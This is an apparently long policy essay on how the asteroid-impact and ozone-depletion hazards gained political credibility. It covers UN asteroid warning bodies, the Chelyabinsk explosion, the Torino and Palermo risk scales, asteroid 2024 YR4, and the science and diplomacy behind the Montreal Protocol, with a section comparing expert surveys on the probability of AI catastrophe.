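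In *Introduction to IAWN and UNCOPUOS* (2014), Sergio Camacho, the Mexican chairman of Action Team 14, describes a bottom-up approach. The team of experts passed its recommendations to a working group of governments, and they then went through the subcommittee and COPUOS to the General Assembly. The government bodies below the Assembly all work by consensus, so the Assembly normally adopts what they send it without a vote.

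This route is slow, but it is a good way to avoid the giggle factor. No foreign minister had to propose to the General Assembly that it protect the world from asteroids. Each body could say that it was only endorsing the work of the one below, and the process began with experts whose colleagues expected them to talk about asteroids. The UN General Assembly finally welcomed the recommendations on 11 December 2013, in paragraph 8 of *International cooperation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (2013), a long resolution that also covers space debris. Probably very few of the people who approved it felt that they were risking ridicule.

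### What Chelyabinsk added

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The shock wave shattered windows and injured more than 1,000 people. The space subcommittee was then halfway through its session in Vienna, where it was due to consider the Action Team's recommendations.

Asteroids were already going to be unusually prominent at the session. A week earlier, the UN Information Service's *The potential threat of asteroids among the key topics of Outer Space* (2013) had noted that another asteroid, 2012 DA14, would pass close to the Earth on 15 February. Delegates had expected that evening's flyby to be a convenient illustration of the threat, but the explosion came first, that morning. Detlef Koschny of the European Space Agency asked whether it was "a cosmic warning shot" in an interview for David's *United Nations Reviewing Asteroid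 Impact Threat* (2013).

Chelyabinsk is the best test of a focusing event in the history of this hazard. It was sudden and rare, it hurt people in one identifiable place, and officials and the public learned of it at the same time from videos shot by Russian drivers. Unlike the comet, it also occurred while delegates were considering a text, so comparing versions of that text shows what they changed.

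| Proposal | Draft of December 2011 | Experts' version, presented 18 February 2013 | Governments' version, adopted 22 February 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning network | yes | yes | yes |
| Group to plan space missions | yes | yes | yes |
| Separate group on disaster planning | no | yes | no |
| International body to oversee the response | yes | no | no |
| Cost to the UN budget | none | none | none |

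The United Nations draft *Near-Earth objects, 2011-2012* (2011) already included the two groups that exist today, and the condition that they cost the UN nothing, fourteen months before the Chelyabinsk explosion. The most ambitious proposal, for a body to oversee the world's response to a threatened impact, had disappeared by the time Camacho (2013) addressed delegates in *Report of the Action Team on Near-Earth Objects*, three days after the explosion.

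He presented three proposed bodies, and four days later the governments accepted two. They rejected the disaster-planning group, which would have taught civil-defence agencies about impacts. That choice is odd, because the people of Chelyabinsk needed civil defence far more than a space mission. No mission could have stopped an object nobody had seen coming, but residents who knew that a shock wave follows the flash might have stayed away from their windows. The governments kept part of the idea by instructing the warning network to work with disaster agencies, and they left room for other advisory groups later.

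Chelyabinsk may still have made a difference that the text does not show. Any state could have blocked the recommendations, and doing so would have been awkward when delegates had just expressed sympathy to Russia. But the United Nations report on the session does not mention any state that wanted to block them, and the work was already due to finish in 2013. That October, Luu (2013), in *Astronauts and cosmonauts call for global cooperation on asteroid threat*, attributed the UN's measures to 12 years of discussion. Luu was writing for the B612 Foundation, a campaign group that would have had good reason to mention Chelyabinsk if it had helped.

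Evidence from outside the UN is mixed. NASA's annual budget for finding asteroids rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $20 million in 2012, then doubled by 2014, so most of the proportional growth came before Chelyabinsk. The B612 Foundation was planning its own space telescope, Sentinel, but later abandoned it after failing to raise enough money, despite the publicity from Chelyabinsk.

The explosion did change what people thought about small asteroids. In 1998 Chapman wrote that the objects in Wood's analysis burn up without endangering anyone on the ground. That is true of the smallest, but *Near-Earth Objects and Planetary Defence*, a brochure from the UN's space office (UNOOSA), now warns that even a 10-metre object could break windows and cause injuries under certain conditions.

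### Practising a deflection

The International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group began work in 2014, so they were already in place when asteroid 2024 YR4 briefly looked dangerous in early 2025. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* cites the case as proof of the UN's vital role.

Deflection has also become much less speculative. In September 2022 NASA tested it by crashing a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened the orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum change for success. The test was close to what Teller had called experimentation, though it used no bomb, and it attracted little of the old mockery. Chinese officials said in 2022 that they hoped to strike an asteroid in 2025 or 2026,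 but plans reported in 2024 put the launch in 2027.

In 2024, five years ahead of a close asteroid flyby, the UN General Assembly declared 2029 the International Year of Asteroid Awareness and Planetary Defence. On 13 April 2029, Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres across, will pass about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth's surface, closer than some satellites. Astronomers have ruled out a collision for at least the next century. The flyby will be rare and visible to the naked eye, but it will not surprise anyone, so it cannot be a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

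States had to do unusually little to give asteroid impact two dedicated bodies, though they did not accept a binding duty. No industry produces asteroids, so states did not have to restrain one or give up anything they wanted. Most of the work was connecting existing telescopes and data centres, and each government could decide how much to contribute. The remedy was also feasible, and it was pleasant to carry out because nearly every asteroid found in a survey turns out to be harmless.

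States have avoided the question of who would decide whether to attempt a deflection and who should bear the risk. A deflection that only partly succeeded could move the point of impact from one country to another. The 2011 draft urged COPUOS to start discussing the possible roles of the Security Council and General Assembly "as soon as possible", but the version that governments adopted in 2013 leaves this out.

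## Risk scales and probability estimates as a source of credibility

At the start of 1994, astronomers had a costed plan for finding dangerous asteroids but hardly any money to carry it out. That January, Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated in a *Nature* paper that an American is about as likely to die from an asteroid or comet impact as in an airliner crash, a comparison people still repeat. Chapman (1998) reprinted the odds for Congress in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*.

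| Cause of death (United States) | Lifetime chance |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicle accident | 1 in 100 |
| Fire | 1 in 800 |
| Electrocution | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 20,000 |
| Airliner crash | 1 in 20,000 |
| Flooding | 1 in 30,000 |
| Tornado | 1 in 60,000 |
| Botulism | 1 in 3 million |

People take air safety and flood defences seriously, so an official could quote the table without sounding far-fetched. She also didn't have to claim that any particular asteroid was heading for Earth.

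### Where one in 20,000 came from

Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, set out the calculation. From craters on the Moon, they estimated that an impact of at least 500,000 megatons happens about twice in a million years. They assumed that it would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide and kill 1.5 billion people. The rest is arithmetic:

- 1.5 billion deaths × 2 impacts per million years = 3,000 deaths a year on average
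- 3,000 ÷ 5 billion people = about 1 chance in 1.7 million per person per year, which they rounded to 1 in 2 million
- over a 70-year life, about 1 in 24,000

Tsunamis from smaller impacts in the ocean might add a few hundred deaths a year, which would bring the lifetime risk of dying from an impact close to 1 in 20,000.

The 1.5 billion figure is the weakest. Morrison and his co-authors defined a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a quarter of humanity, then estimated the smallest impact that would cause one. Their estimate of the impact's energy could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and they admitted that nobody knew how well societies would cope. Lifetime odds anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000 were consistent with what they knew, but the table for Congress gave only the middle figure.

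Some newspapers repeated the comparison seriously. In *Beware bolts from the blue*, Ball wrote in *The Independent* that impacts posed a greater threat than grizzly bears, fireworks and airline hijackings. But NASA still recommended against the proposed survey in August 1995, nineteen months after the odds were published.

Lifetime odds may at least have avoided a misunderstanding, because they contain no long interval that people could mistake for a schedule. In late 1992 Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and a colleague surveyed 200 University of Oregon students who had just read press articles about the impact hazard. The students ranked impacts 14th of 24 hazards, above floods and air travel, so they evidently took the scientists seriously. But when told that scientists expect a civilisation-threatening impact every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years, 38 per cent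 agreed that no such asteroid would appear for thousands of years. A third found the statement unbelievable because they thought nobody could predict that far ahead.

Astronomers themselves have criticised the comparison with air crashes. *The Danger from Asteroid Impact*, from the asteroid-search project ATLAS, calls it misleading because aircraft kill about 100 people every year, whereas an average of 1,000 impact deaths a year represents a billion people dying at once every few million years. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, came to agree that average deaths per year are "meaningless to most people" and argued that society needs to know when and where the next impact will be.

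The average annual loss is still useful to a government deciding how much to spend. By 2005, Morrison wrote, the survey had become a "no brainer" because it cost less than the average annual loss in the United States alone, though he conceded that people had not seen it that way when scientists proposed it. The survey also lowered the estimated average by showing that most large asteroids were harmless. Scientific American's *Threatening Asteroids* estimated an average of 1,000 deaths a year once astronomers had found about three-quarters of the kilometre-sized bodies. Morrison expected the remaining undiscovered large asteroids to account for roughly 100 a year once astronomers had found 90 per cent.

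Some comparisons between asteroid impacts and everyday risks are less fair than others. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, find that an asteroid wider than 140 metres is more likely to hit the Earth than lightning is to strike a given person. This compares an event anywhere on the planet with an injury to one individual. Most people would survive such an impact, so a given person's chance of dying in one is much lower than the chance that one happens.

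### The Torino scale

Lifetime odds describe the whole population of asteroids, so they don't measure the risk from the single asteroid behind a scare. Richard Binzel, an astronomer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began thinking about an alert system in the early 1990s, according to Rayl (2005). After the false alarm over 1997 XF11, Chapman told Congress that scientists, policymakers and the public needed a common language for new discoveries, like the Richter scale for earthquakes, and pointed to Binzel's preliminary version. Astronomers adopted Binzel's system, now called the Torino Scale, at a meeting in Turin in 1999.

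The Torino scale rates an object with a whole number from 0 to 10, based on its chance of hitting the Earth within the next century and the energy the impact would release.

| Level | Current label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No hazard | The chance is effectively zero, or the object is too small to do damage |
| 1 | Normal | A routine discovery; a collision is extremely unlikely |
| 2–4 | Meriting attention by astronomers | A close pass; at levels 3 and 4, at least a 1% chance of local or regional destruction |
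| 5–7 | Threatening | A serious but uncertain threat, from regional devastation up to global catastrophe |
| 8–10 | Certain collision | Local destruction (8), regional devastation (9) or global catastrophe (10) |

A larger object leaves level 0 at a lower probability of impact. *Dealing with the Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Harris and colleagues, 2003) gives the threshold for level 1 as one in a million for an asteroid a kilometre wide and one in 10,000 for one 100 metres wide.

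Binzel wanted the scale to inform people without alarming them, but it originally described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern". In Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*, he said that warnings of very unlikely impacts had frightened people, "the opposite of what was intended". In 2005 astronomers reworded the descriptions, without changing the calculation, to explain that further observations will almost certainly return an object to level 0. In Science News Explores' *Killers from Outer Space*, Binzel compares an early orbit estimate to a baseball that has just left the bat and seems to be coming straight at your head, until a moment later you can see that it will land somewhere else.

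The revised scale also includes guidance on when officials may leave a discovery to astronomers. At level 3, public officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. An official who raises the subject then is following published guidance, so she is less exposed to ridicule than one who relies only on her own judgment.

### The Palermo formula

Specialists need something finer. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, pointed out that an asteroid due in 90 days gets the same Torino rating as one due in 90 years, and that two nearly identical cases can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. They proposed the Palermo scale, which they meant for astronomers and not for the public:

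*PS* = log₁₀ [ *PI* / (*fB* × *DT*) ], where *fB* = 0.03 × *E*^(−0.8)

- *PI* is the probability that the object will hit the Earth on the date in question.
- *E* is the energy of the impact in megatons of TNT.
- *fB*, the background frequency, is the average number of impacts per year with at least that energy.
- *DT* is the number of years until the possible impact.

The formula compares the threat from one asteroid with the background threat from all the others that might hit Earth first. A value of 0 means the two threats are equal, −2 means the asteroid is a hundredth as threatening as the background, and +1 means it is ten times as threatening. Chesley and his co-authors thought values above −2 deserved moderate public interest. When they revised their paper in January 2002, nobody had found an object with a positive value.

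Asteroid 2024 YR4 is a good example. Its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February 2025. An impact would have released energy equivalent to about 8 megatons of TNT.

- *fB* = 0.03 × 8^(−0.8) = 0.0057 a year, or one such impact every 176 years
- *fB* × *DT* = 0.0057 × 7.84 = 0.045
- *PS* = log₁₀ (0.031 / 0.045) = −0.16

One asteroid was therefore about 70 per cent as threatening as everything else of its size or larger put together over nearly eight years.

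Even the sign of this result is uncertain. Eight megatons corresponds to a stony object about 55 metres wide, but early estimates of the width ranged from 40 to 90 metres. At 90 metres, the energy would be about 35 megatons and the result about +0.35. The background frequency is also old, since Chesley and his colleagues fitted it to the 1994 *Nature* paper. Interpolating between Chapman's 2003 estimates gives one impact of at least 8 megatons about every 860 years, which would raise the result to about +0.5. The formula's advantage is that anyone who disagrees with the result can see which input to change.

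### 2024 YR4 and Apophis

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. Astronomers had seen only a very short stretch of its orbit, so they could narrow its position in December 2032 only to a long band that included the Earth. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) explains that new observations shortened this band. While the Earth stayed inside the band, it took up a growing share of it, so the calculated probability of impact rose even though the asteroid had not changed course.

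On 27 January 2025, centres run by NASA and the European Space Agency, and a third in Italy, independently put the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth above 1 per cent. The International Asteroid Warning Network notifies the UN when any object wider than about 10 metres passes that threshold. Its notice of 29 January, the first it had ever sent, gave a 1.3 per cent chance of impact and a possible impact corridor from the eastern Pacific across Africa to South Asia. The asteroid had reached level 3 on the Torino scale and stayed there as the probability more than doubled. Over the same period, its Palermo scale rating rose from about −0.5 to −0.2.

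The 1 per cent rule matters more for the giggle factor than either scale does. Governments had accepted the procedure years earlier, so no official had to decide whether the story was alarming enough to mention. Morrison, Harris and colleagues wrote that before the procedure existed, guidelines were informal and whoever had found the threat decided whether to go public.

Aarti Holla-Maini, the director of the UN's space office, then wrote to the Secretary-General, António Guterres. This was the office's first warning to a UN chief about an asteroid, according to a report in *The Guardian* relayed by Lenta.ru. She recalled that it was not a simulation or a drill. The space agencies' planning group considered using a spacecraft to change the asteroid's path. By 23 February, less than four weeks after the chance of an impact with Earth had passed 1 per cent, further observations had almost ruled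 one out.

A small chance remained that the asteroid would hit the Moon instead. A lunar impact was never likely, although Lenta.ru said specialists expected one. Space Daily reported in August 2026 that astronomers had since ruled it out.

Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System* gives the peak ratings of Apophis in December 2004 as Torino 4, still the highest for any object, and Palermo 1.10, about 13 times the background risk. Astronomers briefly gave it a 2.7 per cent chance of hitting the Earth on 13 April 2029, then found it in images from the previous March, which ruled out an impact on that date. The world was preoccupied with the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December, and no procedure required anyone to notify the UN. Twenty years later, a much smaller asteroid with a lower rating on both scales prompted a letter to the Secretary-General. The procedure and the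 institutions behind it probably explain the difference more than the numbers do.

Officials could still lose patience with frequent alarms, because nearly all of them end in an all-clear. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) proposes judging a new threat partly by how often monitoring systems announce similar ones. In a hypothetical example, if asteroids of a certain size hit once in 1,000 years and astronomers announce five threats of that size a year, about one announcement in 5,000 is followed by an impact. Morrison, Harris and colleagues were concerned that if the threshold for warnings were raised, astronomers might make fewer follow-up observations and take longer to dismiss each threat.

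### Asking people for the odds of an AI catastrophe

Researchers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the asteroid's orbit, but for the chance of an AI catastrophe they have to ask people for estimates. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 per cent of those it contacted. It worded the questions differently for different groups.

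| Event | Answers | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% |
| The same outcome, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% |
| The same outcome from AI within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% |

The second event is only one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. This need not mean that anyone contradicted themselves, because different people answered each question and many chose round numbers. But it does suggest that the respondents had no calculation to consult. The same survey's combined forecast gave even odds by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but only by 2116 that every occupation could be automated.

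The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term questions. The participants spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. The two groups' median probabilities for AI-caused disasters before 2100 stayed far apart.

| Event before 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
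|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters can explain the gap by saying that people who already fear AI are more likely to specialise in its risks, while AI experts can say that superforecasters know too little about the technology. Both groups have made some poor forecasts on shorter-term questions. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and AI experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. However, the institute found little relationship between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their beliefs about extinction.

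A smaller project brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. After eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' had risen only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

The format in which people answer can affect their risk estimates more than who they are. When the institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked another group for odds of "1 in" some number and showed them examples of rare events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, and an official could honestly cite either figure.

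AI has no accepted equivalent of the Torino scale. In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and OpenAI rates its models' capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity. These schemes classify what a system can do and which precautions it needs. Unlike the Torino scale, they don't include the probability that a disaster will happen. The companies also rate their own products, whereas three separate centres calculated the orbit of the asteroid 2024 YR4.

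### Whether officials should use such numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in July 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, they wrote, but no past events are similar enough to an AI catastrophe. Forecasters can also use a well-tested model, as scientists do for asteroids, but no such model exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they described as feelings dressed up as numbers. A good record of forecasting elections or wars would not help much, because nobody can check whether a forecaster who gives an unprecedented event a 1 per cent chance should have said 0.01 per cent. They also argued that governments must justify restricting what people do, and that a number without a method behind it is not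 a justification.

One reply is that governments cannot avoid judging how large a risk is. A minister who spends nothing on AI risk is acting as if it were small, and a stated probability at least lets others dispute that judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that she should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. This works for cheap measures such as incident reporting, but it helps less with expensive ones, where the decision may depend on whether the risk is nearer to 0.1 per cent or 20 per cent.

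The asteroid figures were also partly guesswork. The plausible range in 1993 spanned a factor of 20. The tournament's medians for extinction by AI differ by a factor of eight, but medians hide most of the disagreement, and the concerned and sceptical groups' estimates ended up more than 150 times apart. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic knew their range was so wide because the energy at which an impact becomes a global catastrophe was uncertain, and physicists could work on that. Nobody has identified a measurement that would bring the two groups on AI into agreement.

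Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent for extinction from AI is 19 times Chapman's figure of 0.02 per cent for a kilometre-wide asteroid impact this century, which humanity would probably survive. Someone who trusts both numbers must conclude that AI deserves far more attention than asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the comparison, since the asteroid figure comes from craters and telescopes and the AI figure from a questionnaire. Their objection is convincing if the two estimates are supposed to be equally reliable, but less convincing as a reason to ignore AI, because a risk can be large even if nobody knows how to calculate it.

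Surveys of AI researchers are better evidence of what experts believe than of how likely a catastrophe is. They show that many researchers assign the danger a probability well above zero, which makes it harder to dismiss a worried official as eccentric. A list of respected names can do this without a probability estimate, and the statement on extinction that many AI scientists signed in 2023 did not include one.

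The estimate for 2024 YR4 had three kinds of support that no AI estimate has. Astronomers could compare the asteroid with a large population of similar objects. Separate teams could apply the same published methods to the same data. And a few weeks of observation settled the question, whereas nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction by 2100, and an incorrect one may not be disproved until then.

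Governments could still copy the 1 per cent rule without agreeing on the probability of an AI catastrophe. They would need to agree in advance to notify other states if a safety test produced a specified result and a second laboratory reproduced it. This would be harder to arrange than the asteroid rule, because anyone with a telescope can check an orbit, but an outside laboratory would need access to the AI system to repeat the test.

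## Ozone depletion and the work of evidence and expert authority

In 1987 states accepted a binding duty to protect the ozone layer, thirteen years after two chemists first suggested that spray cans could damage it. No state has accepted a comparable duty for asteroids, even though astronomers agreed about how asteroids could cause harm, while atmospheric scientists spent most of those thirteen years without agreeing about how ozone could be depleted. This makes ozone the best case for the claim that evidence and authority overcome ridicule.

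### Spray cans and the stratosphere

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy some of this ozone.

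Companies liked CFCs because they react with almost nothing. They don't burn or poison people, so they had replaced more dangerous gases in refrigerators, and by 1968 annual sales of aerosol cans that used them had reached 2.3 billion, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. Molina and Rowland pointed out that such stable gases have nowhere to go but up. Rain does not wash them out and sunlight near the ground cannot break them apart. After years of drifting they reach heights where the ultraviolet light is harsh enough to split off a chlorine atom, and two reactions follow:

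- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The second removes a free oxygen atom, which could otherwise have formed new ozone, and releases the chlorine atom to start again. According to teaching notes from Columbia University, each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules. The chain stops when the chlorine reacts with something else, such as methane, although a further reaction can later release the chlorine.

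People found it hard to believe that deodorant and hairspray could damage the ozone layer. The two main CFCs made up fewer than two in every ten billion molecules in the air. Science News' *Freon* (1974) called the idea a "fascinating paradox", because other kinds of pollution create ozone near the ground, where it harms lungs and plants. Nobody had measured any loss of stratospheric ozone either. Molina and Rowland had predicted the loss from reaction rates and a simple model of how gases rise.

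Their model also implied that waiting for proof would lead to greater ozone loss. CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, and even if production stayed constant, their concentration would rise to 10 to 30 times its level at the time. Any ozone loss would keep growing for a while after production stopped.

### From science fiction to sunglasses

Rowland took the warning to the public because, as he told the Los Angeles Times in *Ozone Warning*, he had realised that "no one else is going to". In Granovetter's terms, he had a threshold of zero. According to the article's headline, he "Paid Heavy Price". According to *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, by the British environmental campaign group EIA, critics called the two chemists scaremongers, and the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* implied that they worked for the KGB.

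The most quoted insult is that the theory was "a science fiction tale", "a load of rubbish" and "utter nonsense". The quotation comes second-hand from Greenpeace (1997), which attributes it to the chairman of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, and cites a trade magazine of 16 July 1975. EIA gives the words as "pure science fiction" and credits an unnamed senior official. Someone at DuPont probably said something like this, but the speaker and the exact words are uncertain.

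Unlike makers who warn about their own technology, DuPont publicly asked for more facts, and it worded the request carefully. In an advertisement in *The New York Times* on 30 June 1975, it promised to stop making any fluorocarbon that reputable evidence showed to be a health hazard through ozone loss. The promise required no immediate action, but opponents could quote it later.

Ridicule did not hold the subject back for long. NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* recounts that within about a year of the theory's publication, Johnson Wax, a large American maker of aerosols, said it would give up CFCs and Oregon passed a ban. The US National Academy of Sciences began a review. By the summer of 1976, an article in Perfumer & Flavorist (1976), a trade magazine for an industry whose products filled many of the cans, discussed whether the model's chemistry was accurate and complete, and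 noted that new laboratory measurements had lowered the estimates of ozone loss. Whatever its motive, this was an argument about evidence, and the Academy's report that September broadly supported Molina and Rowland.

Eleven years later, it was a sceptic who was ridiculed. In May 1987, while the Reagan administration was negotiating a treaty to cut CFCs, Donald Hodel, the secretary of the interior and a firm opponent of regulation, suggested to a cabinet council that the government consider a publicity campaign for hats, sunglasses and sun cream instead. Campaigners called this the "Ray-Ban Plan", and a spokesman for the company that made Ray-Bans offered to set Hodel up as a distributor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer*. David Doniger, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, pointed out that animals and crops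 would not wear sunglasses. A week later, according to TIME's *Environment*, people were still laughing, and Hodel had retreated to saying that his plan was only one of several options.

Doniger helped prompt the laughter. He recalls in BackStory's *Saving the Ozone Layer* that a contact told him what Hodel had said in the cabinet meeting, and that he then called reporters.

Hodel's proposal was also an easy target because by then the State Department, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the main American manufacturers all supported an international agreement. As the threshold argument would predict, the official with the least support was the one mocked, so the mockery is weak evidence of whether the science was settled. In fact, nobody had yet proved what was destroying ozone over Antarctica. The ridicule did not defeat Hodel's position either, since a month later the president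 still had to choose between it and the State Department's. It may even have hurt the treaty's supporters. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, a campaign newsletter, claimed that foreign governments found it hard to take American proposals seriously while Hodel's was in circulation.

### What came before what

The dates rule out a popular account in which scientists found a hole in the ozone layer and proved that CFCs had caused it, and governments then banned CFCs.

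| Decision | Newest evidence at the time | Evidence still to come |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on CFCs in most aerosols, October 1978 | Laboratory chemistry and models | Any observed loss of ozone |
| Vienna Convention, 22 March 1985 | The same, with lower forecasts of loss | Paper on the ozone hole, 16 May 1985 |
| Montreal Protocol, 16 September 1987 | The ozone hole, with its cause in dispute | Results of the Antarctic flights, about two weeks later |
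| DuPont's decision to phase out CFCs, 24 March 1988 | The flights, and the Ozone Trends Panel's report of 15 March 1988 | |

The aerosol ban rested on a theory that a respected academy had endorsed. It was also easy to introduce, because people could switch to pumps, roll-on deodorants and sprays with other propellants, and few voters would oppose it. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by 1984 world production had exceeded its pre-ban level.

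Delegates adopted the Vienna Convention eight weeks before the paper on the ozone hole appeared, so the hole cannot explain the agreement. Forecasts of ozone loss were also falling. In 1979 the National Academy projected an eventual loss of 16.5 per cent, but by 1984 it projected only 2 to 4 per cent. States could still agree because the convention required little of them and did not limit any chemicals. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), it recognised ozone depletion as a global problem and set up cooperation on research, observation and scientific assessments.

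The May 1985 paper by Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey was a shock. The ozone above their station at Halley Bay each October had once been enough to form a layer about 3 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure, but by 1984 it was enough for only about 2 millimetres. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) states that the paper blamed CFCs. Farman's team did suggest CFCs as the cause, but had no chlorine measurements to prove it. Other scientists soon proposed instead that solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone, or that the winds had changed and were lifting ozone-poor air from below.

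The hole was also awkward for supporters of the chlorine theory, because their models had not predicted it. Molina and Rowland had assumed that all the reactions took place between gases, and noted that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles. Those reactions turned out to be decisive over Antarctica. Icy clouds form there in the winter darkness, and reactions on their surfaces release chlorine from harmless compounds. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle that hardly needs the free oxygen atoms in the 1974 reactions.

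Formal negotiations on a protocol began in December 1986, when diplomats had known about the Antarctic ozone hole for a year and a half. The discovery must have made the subject feel more urgent. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the talks had relied on forecasts of gradual worldwide ozone loss and set the hole aside. He had a reason to play down its influence, since a treaty looks more like a diplomatic achievement if no emergency forced it. Even so, nobody at the talks could have cited the hole as proof against CFCs, because its cause was still unexplained.

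That proof came from instruments that NASA flew from southern Chile into the hole in August and September 1987. They detected neither the extra nitrogen oxides that the solar theory implied nor the rising air that the wind theory implied. On the flight of 16 September, the day delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol, the concentration of chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rose steeply just where ozone fell. The results came out about two weeks later, so they can't have influenced the treaty.

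In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists organised by NASA, reported that ozone over the latitudes of the United States and Europe had declined by 1.7 to 3 per cent since 1969. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times had quoted an estimate that each 1 per cent decline would cause 20,000 more skin cancers a year in the United States. By that estimate, the decline the panel reported would cause 34,000 to 60,000 extra cases a year.

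DuPont's chairman had told three senators on 4 March that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the panel reported, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. This is about as close as the history gets to an experiment on the effect of evidence, because little else about DuPont's business can have changed in twenty days. The panel may have changed DuPont's view of the chemistry, or only its view of what governments would do. In 1990 states agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, whereas the original protocol had required them only to halve it.

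### Scientists, diplomats and manufacturers

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share a view of a problem and advise governments on it. Haas (1992) developed the idea for the study of international politics in *Introduction*. Members share values, beliefs about causes and standards for judging evidence. Other scientists may share these too, but members of an epistemic community also want a particular policy. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas applied the idea to ozone. He argued that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and affected the timing and strictness of the rules. In his account, they did this partly by persuading individuals and partly by taking control of the channels through which governments made decisions.

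If Haas is right, governments with more of these experts close to them should have acted first. The United States fits this pattern. It pushed hardest for a treaty, and most of the scientists that UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists from his account worked there. But environmental groups there had also sued, and the State Department expected the courts to force the EPA to cut CFCs if the talks failed.

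Benedick's *Ozone Diplomacy* gives more credit to negotiation and American leadership. The book is hard to use as evidence against Haas's account, because Haas counts both Benedick and his superior, John Negroponte, as members of the community. If a diplomat's skill counts as the influence of experts, no evidence of skilful diplomacy can weaken Haas's theory. Haas could reply that scientists recruiting diplomats is what he set out to explain.

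Declassified records that the National Security Archive published in 2024 show how little the scientific evidence alone settled. In February 1987 Paul Gigot, on the staff of the president's Domestic Policy Council, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the evidence justified cutting CFCs. He also warned that the administration might find itself allied with Germany's Green Party, an argument from embarrassment. Interior, Commerce, Agriculture and the budget office also had doubts and opposed cutting CFCs by more than 20 per cent, while the State Department and the EPA wanted a further 30 per cent.

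Economists helped break the deadlock. The president's Council of Economic Advisers was initially sceptical of regulation, but in May it calculated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs. The extra 30 per cent cut would save another 78,700 lives. These figures were projections, and their accuracy depended on the theory behind them. But the calculation turned a disputed reaction in the stratosphere into deaths from cancer, which any cabinet member could weigh against the price of refrigerators.

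On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA both supported. Benedick credited Shultz's interventions, and TIME adds a personal reason, Reagan's own recent trouble with skin cancer. The records don't settle what changed his mind.

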